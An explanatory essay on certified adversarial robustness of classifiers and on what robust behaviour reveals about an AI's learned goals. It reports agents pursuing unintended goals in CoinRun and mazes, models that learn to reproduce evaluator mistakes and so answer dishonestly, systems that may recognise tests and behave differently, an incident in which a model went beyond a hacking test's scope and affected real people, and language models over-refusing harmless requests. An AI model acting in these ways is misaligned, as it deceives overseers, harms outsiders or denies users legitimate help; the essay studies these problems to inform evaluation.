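*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave a way to certify a classifier without analysing its weights. The method builds a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer.

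Let pA be the probability that f gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the answer of g. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.33 and −2.33, and R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

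The proof works because moving an image by δ moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. For a small δ the old and new clouds overlap heavily, which limits how much the vote can change. With two classes, the vote changes fastest if f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. The probability of the winning answer then falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, this probability starts at 99% and falls to 91% when the image has moved by 0.5, to 63% at a distance of 1, and to 50% at 1.16, where the other class can win. For any other f with the same starting vote, the probability is at least as high at each distance.

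Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger distance from the vote alone. For every perturbation longer than R, some classifier with the same pA and pB would change its answer. The radius depends on f only through those two probabilities, so it doesn't distinguish between classifiers that reach them using different features. If one classifier recognises cows by their shape and another by the grass, and both answer "cow" on 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph, their certificates for that photograph are identical.

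The theorem is exact, but nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence bound on pA. They set pB to one minus that bound. If the bound is above one half, the program returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains. With their settings, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius.

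More samples give a larger radius because the allowance for sampling error is smaller. If 99% of the copies get the winning answer, this allowance reduces the radius in the example from 1.16 to about 0.99 with 1,000 copies, but by only about 0.02 with 100,000.

Sampling also affects how the classifier behaves in use. Near the edge of the certified ball, the winning answer may get barely more than half the votes. It still has the true majority, but a program that counts only a sample of the votes may be unable to confirm this and may therefore abstain. An attacker could exploit this to make the classifier abstain often. The certificate also applies only to g, so f may still have an adversarial example very close to the original image.

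### Bounds computed from the weights

Interval bound propagation needs no sampling. It replaces every number inside the network with a range that is certain to contain it. At the input, each pixel can lie anywhere within ε of its original value, which is an ℓ∞ budget of ε. Suppose the ranges entering a layer have centres μ and half-widths r, and the layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b. The new centres and half-widths are

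μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the weights with their minus signs removed. A ReLU is simpler, since the method just applies it to both ends of the range. At the last layer, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains, this gives a guaranteed lower bound on the gap between the score of one class and the score of every other. If all these gaps must be positive, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer.

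The ranges are often much too wide, because the method doesn't track how numbers depend on one another. Suppose two hidden units both copy a pixel that lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so researchers train networks specifically to keep the ranges narrow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval bound propagation as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

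Another approach, the subject of the tutorial by Brau and colleagues, limits how fast the network's scores can change. If the vector of scores can move by at most L times the distance the image moves, the answer is stable within an ℓ2 distance of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

The limit L on how fast a network's scores can change matters more than the gap between the scores. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2, but changing the image by about 0.07 eliminated it. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a gap of only about 0.34.

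All these theorems assume exact arithmetic, but the program that issues certificates rounds its numbers and may contain mistakes, so its certificates can be wrong. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable errors in one published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images as robust within an ℓ2 distance of 1.58, but an even larger share had adversarial examples within that distance. A common method of estimating L approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large.

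### Valid certificates for wrong answers

A classifier that labels every image "cat" never changes its prediction, so its true radius is infinite everywhere. (Randomised smoothing with 100,000 samples would certify only a little under 4σ, because even unanimous samples don't rule out a different prediction on unsampled noise.) On a test set with ten equally common classes, this classifier labels only the cats correctly, so its certified accuracy is 10% at every radius.

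That low figure reveals the problem. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends always reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy, because a degenerate model like this one can score misleadingly well on certified accuracy alone. This helps, but it is not enough when the classes are unbalanced. If 95 of 100 patients in a test set are healthy, a program that calls everyone healthy has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% certified accuracy at any radius. Its failure shows up in its accuracy on the sick patients, which is zero.

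Like the constant classifier, which has learned nothing, a classifier that is usually right can produce valid certificates for wrong labels. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed this in *Breaking certified defenses*, using smoothed classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They altered photographs by more than the certified distance while keeping them natural-looking. The classifiers mislabelled the altered photographs and produced valid certificates for the wrong labels. One picture of a black swan, for example, received the label "hook" with a large certified radius.

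On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger average radii than natural ones at all four noise levels tested. At σ = 0.5, the averages were 0.65 for altered images and 0.47 for natural ones. On ImageNet at the same noise level, altered images averaged 0.38 and natural ones 0.61. The ImageNet results at the two higher noise levels don't fit the paper's general statement that altered images get larger radii on average. However, the researchers tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet photograph, and a wider search might have found larger radii.

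These results do not contradict the theorem. The classifier answers "swan" everywhere in a ball around the original picture and "hook" everywhere in a ball around the altered one, and the two balls don't overlap. The second certificate correctly rules out only an attack that changed an image the classifier labels differently by less than R. The actual attack made a larger change, which the certificate does not cover. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that people should be cautious about treating certificates as a sign that a label is correct.

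A large radius might still be a useful sign that a classifier is right about an ordinary photograph, if its votes tend to be more unanimous when it is right. Someone would have to measure that tendency for each classifier. On the altered CIFAR-10 images, a large radius would be misleading.

### From one image to a test set

Certified accuracy also accounts for correctness, because it uses labels. At a given radius, it is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate of at least that radius. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, this is a lower bound on the model's robust accuracy on those images, and it does not depend on how good the available attacks are.

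The evidence that the model's answers are correct still comes from human labels, and it applies to the labelled images. It extends to the ball around each image only if the right answer is the same throughout the ball. That condition failed for the certified MNIST network, which kept its answers on altered digits that people had relabelled. Certified accuracy is a statistical estimate for new images drawn in the same way as the test set, and it gives no guarantee for images from another hospital or camera.

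The table shows some of the best published results. The first four rows come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which limits how fast scores can change. The last three come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), which uses randomised smoothing.

| Method and images | ℓ2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
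|---|---|---|---|
| Limited rate of change, CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Limited rate of change, CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Limited rate of change, ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Limited rate of change, ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, ImageNet | 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
| Smoothing, ImageNet | 1 | 79% | 64% |
| Smoothing, ImageNet | 3 | 68% | 29% |

Smoothing has improved a great deal since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Hedayatnia and colleagues use a diffusion model with 552 million parameters to remove the noise from each copy before a classifier with 87 million parameters labels it. The theorem still applies because it assumes nothing about f, so f can be the two networks combined. Their 74% figure comes from only 100 ImageNet photographs, so it could easily be off by eight or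 nine points.

The classifier did not get 21 of the photographs in that sample right at the smaller radii. Some of these may have certificates of 0.5 or more for the wrong label, but certified accuracy does not count them. A user who receives a certificate for a new photograph has no correct label to check it against, and so cannot tell whether the certified label is right.

The ImageNet network that Hu and colleagues certified has 2 billion parameters and appears to be the largest certified without sampling. It doesn't use attention, the central operation in the transformers behind chatbots, because standard attention has no limit on how fast its output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified by this approach at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box, but it needs thousands of runs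 for each certificate.

Even the larger radii are far too small to cover a change of background. An ℓ2 budget of 1 can change one colour value from 0 to 255, or 1,000 values by 8 each. Research on ℓ∞ certificates also uses small budgets. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) lists 2/255 for CIFAR-10 and 1/255 for reduced-size ImageNet images as benchmarks, each a quarter of the usual attack budget for that dataset.

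Certified accuracy also depends on how tight the proof is. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* compares two CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture and ordinary accuracies of 81.6% and 81.1%. At a radius of 0.05, one had 75.8% certified accuracy and the other 51.7%. A much tighter proof was available for the model with 75.8%, so its answers may not have been that much more stable.

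### Rotation, blur and other named changes

A pixel norm treats a rotated photograph as a huge change, although the rotated car in it is plainly still a car. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, certify the transformation itself. Their certificates have the form

g(φ(x, α)) = g(x) for every α in S

where φ is a transformation such as rotation, α is its strength and S is a range of strengths, for instance all angles from −30° to 30°. For brightness, the classifier g takes its vote over randomly brightened and darkened copies instead of noisy ones. The proof is relatively easy when applying a transformation twice is the same as applying it once at another strength, as when raising the brightness by 0.1 and then by 0.2 raises it by 0.3. Rotating a digital image is harder because the computer has to interpolate between pixels, so the method must also bound the interpolation error.

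This threat model is more realistic than small pixel changes. Random brightness changes of up to 40% cut one ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. Li and colleagues certified 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30° either way. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) reports the following certified accuracies on ImageNet.

| Transformation | Certified range | Certified accuracy |
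|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | −0.4 to 0.4 | 69% |
| Contrast factor | 0.6 to 1.4 | 68% |
| Gaussian blur parameter | 1 to 4 | 59% |
| Horizontal and vertical shift | −56 to 56 pixels | 49% |

Certificates for transformations such as rotation, blur and brightness changes more often prove stability that designers want, because people chose these transformations expecting them to leave the correct label unchanged. But transforming a photograph of a cow also transforms the grass behind it in the same way. A classifier that relies on the grass could therefore receive all of these certificates, and one that gives every image the same label receives them automatically.

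A certificate could rule out reliance on the background if it covered every possible background. This is easy in the three-number example, where one can hold the shape and the faint pattern fixed and try to prove that the output is the same for every value of the background. The background classifier would fail this test. Photographs would require a mathematical description of all the backgrounds a cow could stand in front of, with the cow unchanged, and a few parameters like angle or brightness can't supply that. Even then, the constant classifier would pass, because its output never changes. Proofs that an output stays the same can rule out features a model might have used, but to show that the model uses the animal's shape, one also has to change the shape and see the answer change.

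Two texts can be close by a formal measure and still differ greatly in meaning. Brau and colleagues describe certificates for language classifiers, with distance measured by the number of edits to the input. A single edit turns "it is now safe" into "it is not safe", and a certificate that covered this edit would guarantee that the classifier gives both sentences the same label.

### Certifying a representation

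Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify a network's internal representation of an image instead of its final answer. They apply smoothing to encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other models to use. Their smoothed encoder averages the representations of many noisy copies of the image. They measure the similarity of two representations by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

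Let c be the average cosine between the representation of an image and those of its noisy copies, and let S = (1 + c)/2. For any perturbation with an ℓ2 size of at most ε, the cosine between the original representation and the smoothed representation of the perturbed image is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. If c = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the guaranteed cosine is about 0.75 for a perturbation of 0.25 and reaches 0.5 at about 0.49. Xia and colleagues define the certified radius as the distance at which this guarantee falls to 0.5. At σ = 0.5, adding a denoiser and a second small network raised the average radius from 0.101 to 0.455 for CLIP and from 0.134 to 0.514 for SigLIP 2, another model that matches images with text.

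This certificate is useful because many systems can share one encoder. For example, when a system picks the caption closest to an image, the guarantee can extend to that choice if the best caption is closer than the others by a large enough margin. A cosine of 0.5 is a loose guarantee by itself, since it allows the representation to rotate by up to 60°.

In this work, a "feature" is the list of numbers the encoder produces, not an intended feature of the input. The proof compares the lists produced before and after a perturbation, just as an ordinary certificate compares two answers. If CLIP represented a photograph of a cow mainly by its grass, a large radius would guarantee that it kept representing the grass. An encoder that gave every image the same list would have a cosine similarity of 1 everywhere and an unlimited radius.

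## What robust behaviour shows about a learned objective

Some AI systems choose actions rather than classify images. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. The designers choose the reward to express a goal. If the agent keeps doing well when its environment changes, one might infer that it has learned that goal, much as one might infer that a robust classifier has learned the intended features.

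An agent's learned objective is the goal that best describes what it pursues after training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define this by the agent's behaviour. A goal is consistent with an agent in a given setting if the agent's behaviour there achieves that goal well. The agent need not represent the goal internally, and several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new setting still has the abilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal instead.

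One of their examples shows how this differs from a loss of ability. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, alongside a bot that visited them in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they instead used a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent got around obstacles as well as before and kept following the bot, even though it could observe the penalties it received. Its skill made the result worse, since standing still or acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

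### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used the game CoinRun, where the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one route. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place.

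The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" always earned the same reward. The coin still had some influence. An agent running right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. The trained agents missed the real coin less often than that.

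Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin at test time, and larger shares increased this further. The original levels already varied a great deal, which had made the agents skilful. The levels with a randomly placed coin made a difference because going right no longer earned the reward in them.

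The agents might have been heading for the wall rather than simply going right, so the researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going right. But the agent's critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, had learned a different goal from the part that chooses actions, and neither goal was the coin. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference to them.

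### What broad robustness shows about the world model

Robustness to a wide enough range of changes proves something about what an agent has learned. The strongest result of this kind is a theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). A causal model specifies which variables in an environment influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict what happens when somebody changes one of them.

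The theorem concerns changes called local interventions. Each one alters a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, for instance by fixing it, adding a constant or swapping true and false. A mixture of local interventions applies each with some probability, which also covers random noise. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy, where utility is a numerical score for how well the task went. Suppose the regret is never more than δ:

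E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ for every mixture σ of local interventions

Here U is the utility, π_σ is the agent's policy after the change σ, and π*_σ is the best policy after that change. For almost all environments, the agent's policies then determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. The errors in the model's probabilities are zero when δ is zero and grow linearly with δ when δ is small. The exceptions are finely balanced environments in which some variable happens to have no effect on expected utility.

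*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives an example of how an agent's choices can reveal a probability. The agent earns one point for correctly guessing whether Y is 0 or 1. When another variable, X, is 0, Y is 0 with probability 0.7, but the tester doesn't know this. The tester sets X to 0 with probability q and otherwise sets Y to 1, so Y is 0 with probability 0.7q. An optimal agent that knows q guesses 0 once 0.7q exceeds one half, that is, when q exceeds 5/7. The tester raises q, sees the guess change from 1 to 0 at 5/7, and divides one half by 5/7 to get 0.7 without ever observing Y.

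Richens and Everitt make three main assumptions:

- The utility function is known.
- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. This holds for classifying a photograph but not for playing CoinRun.
- The best policy depends on the state of the environment. Otherwise, one fixed policy could be robust without any knowledge of causes.

In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), Ceriscioli and Mohan drop the second assumption, so the result also covers agents that change their surroundings as they work, such as factory robots. Their shorter paper, which has the same aim, still assumes a fully specified utility and an exactly optimal agent, and it doesn't recover the probabilities of variables that the decision directly influences.

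The range of changes is demanding because it includes every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, even variables the agent can't observe. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. Small pixel changes and the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions are a tiny part of such a range. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes have learned some of the causal model, but they don't prove how much.

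The assumption that the utility is known matters most for inferring goals. Suppose the agent in the guessing game values a correct guess of 1 twice as much as a correct guess of 0. It would then guess 0 only when the probability that Y is 0 exceeds 2/3. A change of guess at 5/7 would then mean that the agent believes Y is 0 with probability 14/15 (about 0.93) when X is 0. The same observation therefore fits two combinations of goal and belief. The tester could distinguish them by setting Y directly, to 0 with probability r and to 1 otherwise. An agent that values both correct guesses equally would change its guess at r = 1/2, while the other agent would change at r = 2/3.

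Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, describe the general pattern. An agent's policy and its goal together identify its world model, while its policy and its world model together identify its goal. They prove the first for agents that take goals as instructions. If an agent can reach any goal made up of at most n steps, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best agent, its policy determines the probability P of each transition in the environment to within

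√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. The goal is known here because the tester supplies it, and the proof assumes that the agent pursues it competently.

A causal model is also equally useful for many goals. Richens and Everitt prove that it is enough to work out a good policy for any utility defined on the same variables. An agent that knows how jumps, enemies and walls work can use that knowledge to reach the coin or to run to the right.

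Because the theorem measures regret against the intended utility, an agent that fully meets its condition can't have a wrong goal. Such an agent would act as intended after every change in the range, including those that move the coin. The CoinRun agents don't meet the condition, but testers who never moved the coin would not have discovered this.

### Two goals with the same training behaviour

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this problem as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions if the same policies are optimal for both on every training distribution. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between the intended utility U and a rival Ũ, and that on some other distribution every policy optimal for Ũ scores very badly on U. If a training method may output any agent that is optimal in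 training, it may output one that pursues Ũ on that other distribution.

The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. This agent is also optimal for U on the training distributions, so the method may output it. On the other distribution, it performs very badly under U, as assumed.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model trained on a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. The model could learn to give the true answer or the answer the engineer would give. The table compares the two goals on three hypothetical programs.

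| Program | Engineer's verdict | Best answer if the goal is truth | Best answer if the goal is to match the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Has an obvious bug | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Has a subtle bug the engineer would miss | Correct | Faulty | Correct |

If the training set contains only programs of the first two kinds, every label is right and a model with either goal earns full reward. Even ten thousand correct answers are then no evidence for one goal over the other. Testing robustness by renaming variables, reordering functions or moving to a different kind of software doesn't distinguish the goals either, as long as the engineer still judges every program correctly. The two goals lead to different answers only on programs of the third kind.

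The wider aim of the paper is to get AI systems to report what they believe about things people can't check. An answer is honest, by its definition, if it is the one the agent considers most probable. Friedl and colleagues first prove a result that sounds encouraging. If an agent is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are exactly the true ones, so rewarding true answers might seem a good way to produce honesty. They then prove two theorems about agents whose reward comes from an evaluator:

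- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent reproduces those mistakes and so answers dishonestly.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, an indifferent training method may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

The second theorem applies the general result to the goal of saying what the evaluator would say, a rival goal that is present whenever the evaluator is fallible. This goal is much harder to remove than the rival in CoinRun, which arose from an accident of level design and which the designers could have removed by moving the coin. Developers could plant subtle bugs in some programs and label them correctly, which would rule out the goal of matching the engineer's unaided verdict. But the agent could still learn to match whatever label the developers would assign, which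 would be wrong for every bug they don't know about.

### Whether training is indifferent

Both the general result and the second theorem depend mainly on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues define a method as indifferent between two agents if it may output either one "for all the developers know". Indifference therefore depends partly on what the developers know. Even if a method always produced the honest agent, the theorem would still apply to developers who had no way of knowing that. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the bad outcome is likely.

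In practice, training methods favour some goals over others. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Colour and shape had been equally good guides in training, but the agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials in which the red line blocked its way to the gem. If the designers had wanted the agent to seek lines, however, training would have favoured the wrong goal.

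When an agent learns a goal other than the intended one, Langosco and colleagues expect that goal to be easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or because it brings more frequent success. In another of their games, an agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. It trained on mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

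Such a preference can even outweigh evidence in the training data. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze, placing it at random within a region around the top right corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Shah and colleagues describe a game in which shields protect the agent from monsters but only apples earn reward. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer games, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, even though shields had earned it no reward in training. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters during training and behaved as intended.

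The objection to indifference is sound, but it helps only if there is evidence that the training method favours the intended goal. That evidence could come from experiments on similar tasks in which the two goals recommend different actions, for example, but not from more success in situations where they recommend the same one. Developers might also look beyond behaviour, since the impossibility result covers methods that depend only on what the agent does. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to give feedback on honesty.

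### Predicting what an agent will do next

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict its behaviour in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the agent was observed. They then calculate what these observations imply about the agent's behaviour in other environments.

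Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B for a disease that blood pressure also affects. In the observed population, 40% of patients do well on A and 60% do well on B. The developers want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed value. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both reproduce every observed frequency, but for these patients A is the better treatment under one model and B is better under the other.

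| | Do well on A | Do well on B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed population | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure held fixed, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure held fixed, second model | 80% | 40% |

The models disagree about patients whose blood pressure did not naturally have that value. Nobody has seen how those patients would do if it did, so the observations can't settle which model the system uses. They do limit the possibilities. The advantage of B over A, on a scale from −1 to 1, must be at least

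P(blood pressure at that value and good outcome, on B) + P(blood pressure at that value and bad outcome, on A) − 1

which is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1, or −0.4. The same reasoning for A gives a minimum advantage of −0.8. Both minimums are negative, so an observer can't rule out either choice.

Observing the agent in more environments narrows the range. This fits Richens and Everitt's theorem that low regret under every mixture of local interventions leaves only one possible causal model. The details of the change matter too. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows that something about patients will be different but not how, no amount of behaviour from the first environment can rule out any decision.

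Uncertainty about the goal widens the range again. Suppose the medical system pursues its own notion of health, and when the intended measure shows a good outcome, that notion agrees at least 90% of the time. The guaranteed minimums then fall from −0.4 to −0.64 and from −0.8 to −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's notion relates to the intended measure, both minimums fall to −1, and the observer can infer nothing from the behaviour.

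### Searching for situations that separate goals

Broad robustness constrains an agent's model of the world, but it constrains the goal only where the tests make rival goals act differently. Such situations may be rare, and developers may not know which rival goals to look for. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find them automatically. An adversary chooses the levels on which the agent trains, and it looks for those where the agent does worst compared with the best possible play:

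min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

Here π is the agent's policy, Λ is a distribution of levels and G is the agent's regret. The formula has the same form as adversarial training for images, except that the adversary changes the whole situation instead of the pixels. Regret works better than raw reward because an adversary that only minimized reward could choose unsolvable levels, from which the agent would learn nothing about its goal.

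Suppose the cheese is in the corner of the maze in 999 levels out of 1,000, and a perfect score on any level is 1. An agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so ordinary training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could accept it. But an adversary could choose only the levels with the cheese elsewhere, where the agent's regret (the gap between its score and the best possible score) may be close to 1. Because the agent can see the whole level, the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, so an agent within 0.01 of that minimum loses at most 0.01 on any distribution of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove general versions of both results.

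The researchers tested the idea in three grid mazes, varying the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from a rival goal. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents generalised as intended only when that share reached about 10% in two of the mazes and 1% in the third, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded with a share of 1%. The strongest of these methods was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

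That version used an algorithm to calculate the best possible score on each level, which is rarely feasible outside simple games. A more practical version estimated that score from the highest one the agent had achieved on the level. In the maze with keys and chests, agents seldom achieved a high score by chance on the levels that mattered, so the estimates of regret were too low. One regret-based method then did worse than ordinary training. The adversary also needs a way to find levels that separate the goals. When the original levels included none, the strongest method succeeded only if its random edits could create them.

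Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the levels the adversary finds. This assumption is reasonable for cheese in a maze, where a simple automatic check can tell whether the agent reached it. The assumption fails for the code-checking model, because the engineer's verdict is wrong on exactly the programs that separate the two goals. If the engineer missed a subtle bug in a program, an agent that matches the engineer has no measured regret on it, so the adversary would not favour that program. An agent that correctly calls the program faulty is scored as wrong, and training would push it towards the engineer's answer.

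## Robustness as a premise in alignment arguments

An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it pursues the goals its developers intended. People who argue that a system is or isn't aligned often start from robustness. They point out that it withstood attack, that someone has proved something about it, or that a tiny change made it fail. They rarely write out the rest of the argument, and their conclusion usually depends mostly on the premises they leave unstated.

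### Withstanding every attack

In full, the argument from testing runs as follows:

1. The system behaved as intended in every test, including tests in which people or programs tried to make it fail.
2. The tests covered the situations that matter, among them some in which a wrong objective would call for different behaviour.
3. A system with a wrong objective would have acted on it in those situations.
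4. Therefore the system has the intended objective.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but testers observe only the first premise. Hardly anyone defends the argument in this simple form. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a more careful version in its *Risk Report* (2026), arguing that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is unlikely "given our alignment assessment". That claim is one of several lines of support, and Anthropic states it as a probability.

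Even the first premise is hard to establish. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to establish it for one narrow behaviour in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier was supposed to reject every continuation in which someone was injured. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier would miss, sometimes with a tool that helped them edit the text, and the researchers trained the classifier on these examples. After this training, the time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier performed no worse on ordinary text.

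Doubling the attacker's work is a real gain, but a contractor could still expect to find a failure within an hour. The experiment also wasn't designed to show whether the classifier had learned a better concept of injury or just a longer list of phrases associated with it.

Random testing can also miss rare failures. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A million clean tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate of three in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion uses. The calculation assumes that the uses resemble the tests.

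A 2026 case shows how much the second premise can depend on the details of a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the hacking safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of the 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

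On a closed network, the same model could not have reached anyone outside, and AISI might have seen the behaviour in none of its 43 runs. AISI no longer enables internet access by default, which protects the public but removes from routine tests the condition under which the behaviour appeared. Even with internet access, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of missing the behaviour if its true rate was nine in 43.

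Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't fix the problem with the second premise. The code-checking model in the previous section could pass ten thousand tests with either of two goals, because no test distinguished between them. The third premise fails if a system can recognise tests and behaves differently in them. Anthropic lists, as a limitation of its report, the possibility that this awareness is more common than it believes.

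### What a refusal responds to

Refusals in language models are a useful test of the second premise because the alternatives to the intended feature are easy to name. Suppose attackers rewrite harmful requests in every way they can think of and a chatbot refuses them all. It may have learned to refuse what is harmful, or just a wide range of dangerous-sounding wording. It may also refuse almost everything, in which case it is robust because its output hardly depends on the input, like that of a classifier that labels every image "cat".

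Testing a model on harmless requests that sound dangerous can distinguish these possibilities. XSTest, a 2024 benchmark, contains 250 safe prompts worded similarly to unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe prompts.

Xue and colleagues traced refusals of harmless questions to wording that the model had seen in harmful ones. One example is a question about how to get into a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office "legally and securely". They also rephrased such wording in steps, and the models refused less often as it became less similar to the harmful training queries. Every version was harmless, so a model that responded only to harm would have refused none of them. The researchers tested versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, from 2023 and 2024, but newer models show related problems.

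*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fixed the first few words of replies from Olmo-3-7B, a 2025 model, before it had any training as a chatbot. When the reply opened with an apology, the model refused safe and unsafe requests alike, including a question about how to stop a Python process. When it opened with "Okay", the model refused more selectively, more like the finished chatbot versions. The experiment shows that a model can produce refusals that have almost nothing to do with the request, and a test made up only of harmful requests would count those refusals as successes. It doesn't show what triggers refusals in ordinary use, because the researchers supplied the openings.

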